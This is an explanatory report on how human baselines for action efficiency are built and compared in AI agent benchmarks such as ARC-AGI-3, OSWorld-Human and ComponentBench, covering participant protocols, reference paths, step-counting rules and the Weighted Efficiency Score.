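# Human baselines for action efficiency in agent benchmarks

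## What is action efficiency, and why compare it with people?

Action efficiency measures how few actions an AI agent needs to complete a task. An agent here is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its environment, updating its record of that environment and choosing an action. The environment may be a website, a phone app, a whole desktop or a game. An action is one input to the environment, such as a click, a key press or a move. Reasoning inside the agent does not count as an action, however long it lasts.

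Most current agents are built around a language model, which cannot click on anything by itself. A harness, the software around the model, passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out the actions it picks. The choice of harness can determine the result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol in two harnesses. In a puzzle game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the harness retained its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats each pairing of model and harness as one system, and it makes sense to attribute an action count to that whole system too.

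That puzzle game belongs to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 turn-based games that scores agents on their action efficiency relative to people. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys and sometimes click. Without being told the rules or the aim, the player has to discover both by acting, and then complete a series of levels. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported a best score for that model of 99.9% in one harness and 62.7% in a plainer one.

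### Actions, time, tokens and money

An action count shows how much an agent had to do to its environment. Time, money and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) need not rise or fall with it. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on 2,910 short tasks, each involving a single interface component such as a date picker or slider. In two of the four setups, the median agent took exactly as many steps (the benchmark's unit, here one action) as the human reference. But the fastest configuration tested took 3.7 times as long as the person.

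Cost is harder to compare between people and models than actions are, since a key press is the same unit for both. In the plainer ARC-AGI-3 harness, a full run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 at the highest reasoning effort and about $50,000 with the effort set to none, and the more expensive run scored much lower. It may have cost more because a model that is playing badly keeps taking turns, each of which costs money. Human play is no easier to price. ARC Prize puts the fee for its test participants at roughly $12.78 per attempted game and the electricity equivalent of their brains' energy at 0.067 cents, a difference of about nineteen thousand times.

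This simple measure doesn't count thinking. In a third harness, GPT-6 Astra could run its own code, and for a maze game with guards it wrote separate programs to navigate, fight and model the moving patrols. An agent with such tools can rehearse a level in simulation without taking any actions that count. The human participants had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the runs in this harness as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

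Action counts also depend on how much one action can accomplish. *UI-CUBE* (2025) reports that agents needed 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple interface tasks, which took people 5.6 steps. But *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that agents took 96.6% fewer actions than human workers on a set of work tasks, and 96.4% fewer on the tasks that both completed. These results are compatible because a command that runs a script can replace hundreds of clicks. Comparing counts is therefore most informative when the person and the agent have the same controls.

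### What a success rate hides

Researchers usually report an agent's success rate, the share of tasks it completes. *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, finds that the field still relies mainly on this measure. The success rate counts a completed task the same whether the agent took ten actions or ten thousand.

Counting only completed levels can hide large differences in efficiency, as a trial competition for ARC-AGI-3 showed in the summer of 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that one entry, a partly random searcher that kept a map of the screens it had reached, completed 12 levels in 278,158 actions. Another entry, which used a language model, completed 5 levels in 11,890 actions. The searcher completed more levels but took about 23,000 actions for each one, against about 2,400 for the other entry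 (both figures include actions on levels that the entry never finished). The efficiency-based score ranked the language-model entry higher, at 8.04% to the searcher's 3.64%.

The same gap appears on ordinary software. In ComponentBench, the best agent completed 95.2% of the tasks but only 56.1% within the number of steps the person took. The second figure overstates the agent's efficiency, since one agent step in this setup could include up to four actions.

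Efficiency alone can mislead too. *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on mobile apps, reports excess actions and exhausted action budgets alongside accuracy. More accurate agents tended to be more efficient, but the correlation between accuracy and excess actions was fairly loose (-0.46), because some specialised agents took short routes on the tasks they solved and solved far fewer tasks overall. The benchmark also reports that 1,690 of the runs that exhausted their budget contained the same action at least three times in a row. Such repetition is suspicious but not conclusive, since pressing "next" three times is sometimes correct.

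### Four references for one task

A bare count also doesn't account for how many actions a task needs. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the first level takes fewer than 5 actions and the sixth about 50, so an agent that takes 30 actions on each has done badly on the first and very well on the sixth. Dividing a reference count for the task by the agent's count corrects for this. When the reference is a human baseline, the result is the efficiency ratio, and a value above 1 means that the agent used fewer actions than the person.

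Measured efficiency then depends on the reference. In an invented example, somebody must use an office's new heating panel to set the meeting room to 19 degrees on weekday mornings. The optimal path, the fewest actions for someone who already knows everything about the panel, is 12. A caretaker who changes the settings every week takes 15. Ten people who have never seen the panel try it once each. The typical person takes 40 actions, and the best takes 22.

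| Reference | Actions | Reference count divided by the agent's 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal path | 12 | 0.40 |
| Practised user | 15 | 0.50 |
| Best of ten first-time users | 22 | 0.73 |
| Typical first-time user | 40 | 1.33 |

An agent that takes 30 actions is comfortably more efficient than a typical newcomer but only half as efficient as the caretaker. Both results are accurate comparisons with a "human," so a headline that reports either one is close to useless unless it specifies which human was the reference.

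The optimal path is a harsh standard for an unfamiliar task. Even a perfect reasoner cannot know in advance which menu holds the weekday schedule, and would need luck to finish in 12 actions. The advantage of this standard is that it can be calculated without anyone performing the task. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026), on software for laboratory automation, calculates the minimum number of clicks and keystrokes directly from the interface, assuming the user makes no errors. For one crystallization protocol, the minimum was about 3,800 actions by hand and 140 with an AI agent's help. Real scientists would presumably need more in both cases.

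Practised users are a natural standard for routine work. Even brief practice can reduce the number of actions people take. When participants in the study by Yin and colleagues repeated a web task straight after their first attempt, the median number of recorded browser events fell from 37 to 26.5.

The best result among ten newcomers depends on luck and the size of the group as well as ability. Adding ten more participants could lower the 22 but never raise it. ARC Prize had a similar problem. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best player on each level, and that in at least one level an unlucky early choice made the minimum count impossible to achieve, however well the player did afterwards. ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player.

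### Exploration and execution

The spread between 12 and 40 actions comes mostly from people learning how the panel works. ARC Prize distinguishes exploration, which is using actions to learn the rules and the aim, from execution, which is using actions to carry out a plan to reach that aim. The caretaker's 15 actions are nearly all execution. A newcomer also has to explore, and opens the wrong menu, sets the temperature for the wrong room, finds the undo button and starts again.

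The ARC-AGI-3 score covers both, because it counts every action from first contact. To estimate how many actions go to exploration, *ARC-AGI-3* compares the optimal path with the fewest actions any participant needed on each level on their first and only try. On the heating panel, the gap from the optimal path is 10 actions for the best newcomer, 28 for the typical newcomer and 18 for the agent. This method is rough, because an action that tests a guess may also move the task forward, and someone who understands the panel can still press the wrong button.

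Still, the split helps us choose a reference. The agent's 18 extra actions look respectable beside the typical newcomer's 28 if the panel was new to it, but wasteful if it had already learned the manual in training. In that case, the caretaker is the fairer comparison. We can't tell from the count alone which case applies.

Crude methods also lose the most efficiency during exploration. The winner of the 2025 trial competition began one game with nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned which parts of the screen responded. Before the full launch, ARC Prize expected this kind of waste to keep separating AI from people, even in games that an AI could finish. But GPT-6 Astra, in its stronger harness and at the highest reasoning effort, used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now describes a more binary pattern, in which a leading model that grasps the mechanics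 is generally about as efficient as people.

### Why people are the yardstick

The motive for ARC-AGI-3 comes from an argument about intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to the habit of judging AI by its skill at particular tasks. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so the skill is evidence of a general ability to learn. A program's skill is not evidence of the same kind, because its developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skill. In outline, each task contributes

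(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure averages this over a range of tasks, with a weight for the value of each. Priors are the part of the solution that the system already has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information that it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty expresses how far the solution must go beyond what sufficed in training.

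Chollet argues that intelligence can only be measured over a range of tasks, and that the tasks people can do are the only range researchers can currently assess in a meaningful way. He therefore favors comparing machines with people over using a single absolute scale. A fair comparison requires that both can reach the same level of skill and that they start with similar prior knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 tries to meet the second condition with unfamiliar games that contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols and draw only on basic notions such as objects, geometry and simple physics.

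An action count is an imperfect proxy for the experience term in Chollet's formula, because it includes clicks that reveal nothing new and so add no experience. Chollet also lists computation, time, energy and risk as separate kinds of efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* folds these into the action count, a decision it calls "opinionated". The claim that one number can cover them is reasonable for risk, since fewer actions mean fewer chances to blunder. It seems too strong for computation, since an agent can do any amount of computation between two actions, and the benchmark's own leaderboard plots cost on a separate axis.

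*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet meant his definition to be useful and allowed that others could be valid too, which is a much weaker claim than ARC Prize's 2025 statement, "Intelligence is efficiency".

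A human count has a practical use even for someone who rejects all of this. Bai and colleagues point out that an agent working through the same screens as its user may be hard to deploy if it takes needless actions with long waits between them, even when its final answer is correct. A person's count gives some idea of how much of that work the task required. For this purpose the caretaker is usually a better reference than the newcomer, though a test of learning needs people who are new to the task.

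The human baseline can come from trials in which participants attempt the task, or from annotators who write or record a good way to do it. A predictive model of skilled computer use, such as one from the GOMS family, can also produce a baseline without participants.

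## How are action counts measured with first-time participants?

The most direct way to get a human baseline is to give people a task they have never seen and count their actions. Pay, time limits and rules about which plays to keep can all change the count. The ARC-AGI-3 study is the best one to examine because ARC Prize has published its protocol and step-by-step replays of people playing the 25 public games.

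### The ARC-AGI-3 sessions

ARC Prize recruited members of the general public to a testing centre in San Francisco. It neither sought people who were good at puzzles nor balanced the group by education, income, job or age. It did not tell participants that the session was connected to ARC Prize or AI. In each 90-minute session, a participant worked through about nine candidate games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a fixed payment of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game finished.

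Participants knew which controls were available but received no instructions about the game itself. According to ARC Prize, they got the same "system prompt" as the AI models. The models' prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It then gives instructions for replying, but none about using fewer actions. If the human version matched it, participants weren't told to limit their actions either.

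Each participant had one attempt at each game. They were prompted to wrap up after 20 minutes, and the attempt ended at 30 minutes. They could not return to a level they had finished, but they could restart the current level as often as they liked.

ARC Prize ran these sessions on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays while its developers were still making the games. A game was eligible for the benchmark only if at least two people, working independently, finished every level. When a game didn't meet this requirement, the developers checked where players had dropped out, watched the replays and revised the game.

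The study recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 participants at 414 candidate games, 135 of which ended up in the benchmark. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The median was 8.1 minutes for successful attempts and 5.9 minutes for unsuccessful ones, so at least half of the failures ended long before either time limit, presumably because most of those participants gave up.

### Which way each rule pushes the baseline

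ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the baseline for each level at the upper median, which is the middle action count among the people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people completed it. A rule about whose results count therefore raises the baseline if it removes people who finished in few actions or keeps people who took many, and a higher baseline is easier for an agent to beat.

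Participants earned a $5 bonus for each game they finished and nothing extra for using few actions, and their time was limited. This gave them a reason to try things quickly instead of stopping to think, which probably raises the baseline action count. The agent has the opposite incentive because its thinking is not counted. The bonus was a fairly weak incentive, though, since finishing all nine games would have added $45 to a payment of at least $115.

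The same scheme also rewards giving up. *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about the study for the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, which paid people in a similar way. With a fixed 90 minutes and a bonus per solution, participants earn the most by moving on quickly from anything hard. The short median for unsuccessful attempts on ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with this. People who give up on a level are excluded from its baseline, and they would probably have needed more actions than those who finished, so excluding them lowers the baseline. It is unclear which of the two effects is larger.

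**Low-effort sessions.** *ARC-AGI-3* excludes a "small subset" of participants who rushed through the games, often leaving difficult ones to attempt a larger number of easy ones. It attributes this to a misreading of the incentives, but these participants may have correctly seen that the incentives rewarded rushing. Excluding them probably lowers the baseline a little, since people who play like this tend to waste actions. It probably raises the completion rate more, because most of the excluded attempts are failures. The paper doesn't give the number of excluded sessions or the cut-off for exclusion.

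A play counts as an attempt only if it includes more than 30 actions. Someone who quits after 20 actions does not appear in the data, even as a failure. The effect on later levels must be tiny, because hardly anyone could reach them within 30 actions. The rule could slightly raise the baseline for a game's first level if that level takes fewer than 5 actions, because a player could complete it efficiently, lose interest and be left out of the data.

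The 30-minute time limit means that slow players cannot complete the remaining levels. This lowers the baseline if they were slow because they were floundering, since their high action counts are left out, but raises it if they were slow because they thought carefully before each move and so used few actions. Floundering seems more likely in a study that gave people no reason to save actions, so I think the limit makes the baseline somewhat stricter for agents.

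*ARC-AGI-3* reports that some participants solved a level, then reset it to solve it again more efficiently. The protocol doesn't specify how these resets affect the human action count. Suppose a player takes 40 actions to solve a level, resets it and solves it again in 12. The count could be either 52 or 12. The natural reading is 52, because the benchmark is meant to count every action from first contact and its charts plot cumulative actions. Resetting would then raise the baseline. If only the final run counted, the 12 would come from a warm attempt, meaning a repeat of the same task after a reset, and a baseline intended for newcomers would include some rehearsed play.

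The two-finisher rule lowers the baseline compared with what a random sample of candidate games would give, because games that confuse people are revised or dropped and people play the remaining ones relatively well. The rule also lets in some very hard games by luck. If only one person in ten could finish a game, a group of ten players would still include at least two finishers about 26% of the time. The baseline for that game's last level may then be based on only two people, and the upper median of two action counts is the higher one. Two of the public games, bp35 and sp80, had exactly two finishers.

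In *momom2's shortform*, forum critic momom2 calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" games and AI scores below 1% "basically p-hacking", or fishing for a favourable result. The objection is stronger against the 100% figure, which the selection rule guarantees, than against the action counts, because the published rule selects games on whether people finish them, not on how many actions they take. Still, the plays that qualify a game seem to also supply its baseline. Testing the final version on a new group would remove that concern.

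Recruitment and scheduling could also affect the baseline. People who can visit a San Francisco testing centre may have more experience with computers and games than the general public, which would lower the baseline. By the ninth game of a session, a participant is also familiar with the format, even though that game is new to them.

### Figures that disagree

ARC Prize has published three figures for the number of participants. Its post of 14 April 2026 gives 458, the report dated six days later gives 486, and its September publication of the GPT-6 Astra results gives "approximately 500", which is presumably rounded. The difference of 28 between the first two might come from the excluded sessions, but neither document explains it. The difference matters little because each game has its own small group of players.

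*ARC-AGI-3* reports a group of "exactly 10" members of the public for each game. But in the table that ARC Prize released for the public games, only five of the 25 games have exactly 10 plays. Another 19 have between 11 and 15, and lp85 has 54.

The totals don't fit the description either. Dividing 2,893 attempts by 414 candidate games gives about 7 attempts per game, not 10. If each of the 486 participants had played nine games, there would have been nearly 4,400 attempts, about 50% more than the study recorded. Plays of 30 actions or fewer and excluded sessions could account for some of the shortfall, and developers may have withdrawn weak candidates before ten people had tried them.

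The relevant count for the baseline is completions per level. The human data for the public games include 1,614 level completions. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system that plays these games, reports that they have 183 levels, so the average is about nine completions per level. Early levels generally have more and final levels fewer.

Action counts also depend on which version of a game people played. ARC Prize issued new versions of 15 public games in the same release that moved the baseline from the second-best player to the median. If a level changed after the human sessions, its old action count could now be too high or too low. Anyone comparing an agent with the released replays should check that the versions match.

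The September post refers readers to an "ARC-AGI-3 human testing paper" for details, but no such separate paper seems to be public. The post may be referring to the chapter on human calibration in *ARC-AGI-3*, which gives the fullest account of the protocol.

### Why the preview data did not count

ARC Prize already had human data before the controlled study. In the month after it put three preview games online in July 2025, more than 1,200 people played more than 3,900 games. ARC Prize chose not to use these data for scoring because it could not be sure that a player's first recorded run was their first. The data came from logged-in players, some of whom may have played anonymously beforehand.

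Hidden practice lowers action counts, possibly by a lot. Some players repeated the preview games until they reached the theoretical minimum number of actions. A baseline that included such runs would compare an agent's first attempt at a game with a person's later attempts.

A second problem in the preview had the opposite effect and raised the human action count. Many players were unsure which controls worked in a given game, and pressing keys that do nothing adds actions without revealing much about how well people learn the game. ARC Prize responded by displaying the available actions. In the controlled study, participants knew their controls from the start.

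### The same games with more time

For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and had them play the 25 public games while thinking aloud. Participants first had to beat a practice game within 10 minutes. They then had up to 60 minutes for each game, twice the limit in San Francisco, and were promised extra pay for extra time. The instructions prioritized detailed spoken explanations over finishing quickly. Anyone who gave up on a game or ran out of time could not play the rest.

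The published data consist of 144 completed games by 64 people, with 136,876 actions in all, or about 950 per game. The official baseline for the same 25 games is lower, at 17,135 actions in total, or about 685 per game, according to *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

This comparison is loose because the 950 is a mean, which a few very long runs can pull up, while the 685 is the sum of the medians for each level. Some games also appear more often than others among the 144 runs, and talking may change how people play. Still, the difference is in the direction we would expect if a longer limit and a reason to persist let struggling players finish, which gives some support to the idea that the 30-minute cut-off in San Francisco lowers the baseline.

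The recordings also help show what the actions in a first-run count are for. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify stretches of play by purpose, based on what people said and did, and then reviewed the labels. People were pursuing a goal in 47.2% of their actions, only gathering information in 9.1%, and doing both in another 28.4%. Exploration is a large part of the count, but most of it overlaps with attempts to win, so researchers can't simply subtract it from the baseline.

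### Fixing the time and measuring the score

A trial with newcomers can also hold playing time constant and measure how far people get. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI GameStore* with 100 short games that a language model had adapted from popular titles on the Apple App Store and Steam. They recruited 106 participants on Prolific. Each person played ten randomly assigned games, with a single 120-second session per game in which they could retry after failing. Each game therefore had about ten or eleven players, close to the size of the ARC-AGI-3 groups.

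The human reference is the median score, which includes weak players because everyone who plays for two minutes has a score, even if it is zero. This avoids a recurring problem in the ARC-AGI-3 data, where a person who cannot complete a level has no action count for it and is left out of that level's baseline.

As a result, the study does not measure action efficiency. A player who reaches 500 points with 20 key presses scores the same as one who needs 200 presses. Converting the results into action counts would also be awkward because 45 of the games are real-time or reaction-heavy, and holding a key down for three seconds could count as one action or many.

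Ying and colleagues gave the AI models the same two minutes of game time but paused the game every second to let them choose their next inputs. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as people by the clock, and the best of the seven reached 8.5% of the human median. Han and colleagues have since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, in their harness, beat the human median on ten of the games.

Two minutes is also less than a third as long as the median attempt in the ARC-AGI-3 study, where later levels require players to combine rules they discovered earlier. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their games do not yet test long-horizon play. A two-minute score mostly reflects how quickly someone gets started, while an ARC-AGI-3 count can also reflect how they use the rules they have learned.

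## How do annotators write reference paths, and what counts as one step?

Trials with newcomers, such as the ARC-AGI-3 study, are expensive. A cheaper method is to have annotators write a reference path, a sequence of actions they consider a good way to do the task, and use its length as the human baseline. One or two people can cover hundreds of tasks this way, and every task gets an action count because the annotators don't give up.

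Some annotators do the tasks themselves and record what they did. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) includes paths for 794 of the 812 tasks in the web benchmark WebArena, which the paper's authors completed by hand while documenting every step. Other annotators start from existing instructions.

### Paths from forum answers

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) provides reference paths for all 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop computer tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. Two computer science graduate students wrote the paths. Most OSWorld tasks come with a source that explains how to do them, often an answer in an online forum. The students translated its steps into inputs that OSWorld accepts, leaving out exact screen coordinates because these can change between machines. If the source was missing or unclear,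 they worked out the steps themselves and compared them with the benchmark's own solution, such as the "gold" file that a correctly edited document should match.

The students made two passes through the tasks and then checked each other's paths until they agreed. Finally, they performed the actions by hand in the OSWorld virtual machine and confirmed that the benchmark scored every task as a success.

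This replay shows that each path works, but not that it is the shortest. Abhyankar and colleagues describe the paths as the "minimal humanly-perceived steps" for each task, and a later draft of *OSWorld-Human* calls them "optimal trajectories". The first description is better because "minimal" here means that two careful people saw no shorter path, which doesn't prove that none exists.

The paths also don't measure how people behave on a first attempt. The students often had the answer in front of them and could correct a path before anyone counted it, so the paths leave out wrong menus and misread instructions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed OSWorld, notes that the people who tested the original benchmark completed only 72% of the tasks. Their median time was 2 minutes, but a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes. Epoch AI suspects that many of the long times came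 from people learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP, an image editor. Yet GIMP has the shortest average reference path of any application in OSWorld-Human, at 4.6 actions. Reference paths leave out the work of learning a program, so a program that is slow to learn can still have a short path.

Impossible tasks are an extreme case. About 8% of OSWorld tasks can't be done, typically because the application doesn't support what is asked, and the correct response is to report this. Someone who already knows that a task is impossible needs hardly any actions, while someone who doesn't might search several menus before being confident that the feature isn't there.

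The annotators also had to decide what a typical user knows. They allowed keyboard shortcuts because a typical user probably knows them. Outside the operating-system tasks, they ruled out scripts unless the source used one. Both decisions are plausible, but the shortcut rule makes the baseline too strict if many users would use the mouse instead. In the heating-panel example, paths written this way would be close to the caretaker's 15 actions, or even the optimal 12, and far from the typical newcomer's 40.

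Reference paths can also go out of date when task instructions change, because a path written for the old wording may solve a slightly different task. According to Epoch AI, a major update to OSWorld in July 2025 changed most of the task instructions, and its maintainers have changed about another 10% since.

### Three actions or one step?

Suppose an agent has to click on a text field, type a 20-character address and press Enter. That is three actions if the typing counts as one, or 22 if each character counts as one. It could also be a single step, if the agent plans all three actions from one screenshot and sends them together.

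Abhyankar and colleagues publish each path in two forms. The single-action path lists every action separately, with a stretch of typing as one action. The grouped path counts consecutive actions as one step if someone could carry them all out correctly from the same screenshot. For example, clicking on a spreadsheet cell, typing a formula and filling it down the column form one group, because everything needed is already visible. An action that opens a new window usually ends the group. In one example from their conference slides, the single-action path has 11 steps and the grouped path has 2.

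| Application | Single actions | Grouped steps |
|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Chrome (web browser) | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| GIMP (image editing) | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 9.6 | 8.8 |

Grouping actions shortens Calc paths the most because much of the work happens on one sheet. Thunderbird paths hardly change, presumably because their actions keep opening new windows. On a Calc task of average length, an agent that followed the single-action path exactly, one action at a time, would have an efficiency ratio of 1 against that path but about 0.43 against the grouped one, despite taking no unnecessary actions.

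Whether that low score is fair depends on what the benchmark is for. Abhyankar and colleagues wanted to explain why agents are slow. When they timed one agent on 37 tasks, the model calls for planning and for checking its own work took 75% to 94% of the total time. An agent that makes fewer calls would finish sooner, so the grouped path is a useful target for its developers. But it's an odd description of human behaviour, because people watch the screen continuously and have no equivalent of a fresh screenshot and a model call before each click.

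### The Weighted Efficiency Score

To combine success and efficiency in one number, Abhyankar and colleagues introduced the Weighted Efficiency Score (WES). Its main part is

WES⁺ = (1/n) × Σ r × (h/a)

where n is the number of tasks and the sum runs over all of them. For each task, r is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, h is the length of the reference path and a is the number of steps the agent took. The score is the average efficiency ratio, with a zero for every failure. The original version also had a separate penalty, WES⁻, based on how much of its step allowance the agent used up on failed tasks.

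Agent S2, a harness running Google's Gemini 2.5 model, had the top WES⁺ scores in the 2025 comparison. It completed 41.4% of the tasks. In the same runs, its WES⁺ was 28.2% with single actions and 17.4% with grouped steps. Abhyankar and colleagues say they grouped the agents' actions as well as those in the reference paths. But we would expect roughly the same drop from shortening the human paths alone, so grouping probably reduced the agent's own step counts very little.

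Dividing the success rate by these scores gives about 1.5 and 2.4, which Abhyankar and colleagues interpret as the number of steps the agent took as a multiple of the number needed. This is a reasonable rough guide, but it understates the effect of very long runs. If an agent matches the reference on one task and takes four times as many steps on another, its efficiency ratios are 1 and 0.25. They average 0.625, which corresponds to a multiple of 1.6, whereas the two multiples, 1 and 4, average 2.5.

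The 2026 conference version of the paper changed the formula. It multiplies WES⁺ by a penalty for failed runs:

WES = WES⁺ × (1 − average steps in failed runs / maximum steps allowed)

Agent S2's scores fell to 15.6% and 9.6%, and the paper's headline claim rose from 1.4–2.7 times as many steps as necessary to 2.7–4.3 times. Both new scores are about 55% of the old ones, which is what the penalty would produce if failed runs used about 45% of the 50 steps allowed, so the change doesn't mean that successful runs became longer. The new multiples mix the extra steps in successful runs with the steps spent on failures, so presenting them as path lengths is misleading. For successful runs, counted in single actions, the better estimate is still about 1.5 times.

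The penalty also depends on the agent's step limit, which its developers choose. An agent that fails after 22 steps on average keeps 56% of its WES⁺ with a limit of 50 steps and 78% with a limit of 100. Abhyankar and colleagues consider it fairest to use each agent's own limit, but this rewards developers for setting a high limit that the agent rarely reaches.

These agents are now outdated. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results for a revised version of OSWorld, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026 and the leading entry at 90.2%. The multiples from 2025 are very weak evidence of how efficient current agents are.

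Other benchmarks use reference lengths differently, or do without them. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) divides the agent's steps by the reference length and averages the result over successful tasks only. Lower is better, and OpenAI's Operator scored 2.6 while the other agents scored about 1.0. But the other agents tended to commit to one route and get stuck, and the measure excludes the tasks they failed as a result. *Odysseys* (2026) covers long web tasks for which nobody knows the minimum number of steps, so it divides the points an agent earns by the steps it takes. This requires no reference paths, but a flawless run on a long task scores lower than a flawless run on a short one.

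### Two recordings of every ComponentBench task

For each of ComponentBench's 2,910 tasks, Guan and colleagues had one operator complete the task twice while software recorded the clicks, drags, typing and scrolling. They merged consecutive keystrokes, removed accidental resets and kept the shorter pass as the reference path. These paths average 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds, with a median of 2 steps. Because AI models had written the task specifications and built the pages, Guan and colleagues also used the recordings to check the tasks and corrected any that were broken.

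This is closer to a measurement of human performance than OSWorld-Human, but the procedure still favours low counts. ComponentBench's website, *The UI interactions that still break computer-use agents*, describes the recordings as cold and warm, so the second pass repeated a task the operator had just done. Keeping the shorter pass would lower the count even if the operator learned nothing. If each pass is equally likely to take 2 or 3 steps, the average pass takes 2.5 steps, but the shorter of two passes averages 2.25. The operator also did 30 tasks for each of 97 component types, and must have become very familiar with most of them.

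A single operator might also have unusual habits. Guan and colleagues tested this by asking two more annotators to do 278 of the tasks, chosen to cover every component type, again with two passes each. All three people completed every task. They averaged 2.92, 2.90 and 3.14 steps, and each pair had the same count on 71% to 84% of the tasks. The typical ratio between one annotator's count and the median of the others was 1.05. Agents needed 1.27 to 3.02 times the human count on the tasks they solved, so the choice of annotator can't explain the gap between agents and humans.

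This is good evidence that the reference doesn't depend on one person's quirks. It is much weaker evidence of how ordinary users would perform, because all three annotators had a second try and kept the better result. They may also have been unusually skilled. One of the two people Guan and colleagues thank for reference annotations is Xunjian Yin, lead author of BreakingWeb, a benchmark for web agents. Guan and colleagues call the paths practical references, not proof of the best possible performance.

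The table shows how Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model tested on the full benchmark, compared with these paths in four setups.

| What the agent works with | Actions per step | Tasks passed | Within the human count | Within twice the human count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use, a framework with access to the page's structure | up to 4 | 95.2% | 56.1% | 85.3% |
| Screenshot and a text list of page elements | 1 | 89.6% | 74.7% | 82.5% |
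| Screenshot with numbered elements | 1 | 87.1% | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Screenshot only | 1 | 85.4% | 65.0% | 77.8% |

The human paths are so short that small differences in step count contribute heavily to the large gap between 95.2% and 56.1%. If the person took two steps, an agent that takes three misses the target. About three quarters of the gap comes from runs that took more steps than the person but no more than twice as many.

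The 56.1% also makes the agent look more efficient than it is, because each Browser-Use step is a whole model call, which can include several actions. Suppose a person sets a date in four actions, and the agent takes eight actions in two calls. The benchmark records four steps for the person and two for the agent, so the agent seems twice as efficient when it was half as efficient. The limit of 20 steps per task also allows a Browser-Use agent up to 80 actions, compared with 20 in the other setups.

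Even with this advantage, Browser-Use has the lowest share of tasks within the human count. The agent must have made extra calls, perhaps to check its work. A call that only inspects the page counts as a step even though it changes nothing in the environment. Counting calls can therefore overstate the number of actions as well as understate it.

### What a counting rule has to settle

The simplest way to handle batching is to report both turns and steps. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a personal computer, defines a turn as one model call and a step as one executed action, and limits each run to 100 turns. Turn counts help estimate delays and costs, but only step counts have a direct human equivalent.

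For typed text, Guan and colleagues merge keystrokes so that a person's count is comparable with that of an agent that pastes a whole phrase at once. TUINAUT-BENCH, a benchmark for agents in text-based interfaces, counts atomic key events. Either rule can work if it applies to both the person and the agent. In the address example, counting each of the person's keystrokes but treating the agent's typing as one action would give the person 22 actions and the agent 3, making the agent appear about seven times as efficient for the same work. Merging can, however, hide typing mistakes that the person corrects along the way.

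Scrolling needs a similar rule. A person may turn the mouse wheel many times to cover a distance that an agent covers with one command. One sensible option is to count continuous scrolling in one direction as a single action for both. A person waits for a page to load by doing nothing, but some agents have to issue a command to wait. That command sends no input to the environment, so it should count as a model call but not as an action.

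First-run action counts normally include undo commands and resets. A written reference path contains none, because the annotator has removed the mistakes that made them necessary. ComponentBench's recordings can include mistakes, but the cleaning removes accidental resets. If an agent's accidental resets still count, the comparison is biased against the agent, so the same cleaning should apply to human recordings and agent runs.

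Scripts are the hardest case for counting steps. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands, and that scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%. An agent that uses scripts can take fewer steps than a reference path made of clicks without being better at operating the interface. Mixing clicks with code is becoming normal practice, and OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes setups in which a model does this.

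*OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the harness affects step counts on 82 tasks from OSWorld-v2, a newer version of OSWorld, counting each model call as one step. GPT-6 Astra needed 102.1 steps per task when it could only send batches of mouse and keyboard actions. In a harness that also let it write programs and manage more of its own workflow, it needed 33.5, and its average score rose from 67.1 to 75.7. The amount of text it wrote barely changed. In one task, a single 64-line program updated the status of 29 sales contacts. That counts as one step, though a person using the interface would need at least 29 actions and probably many more.

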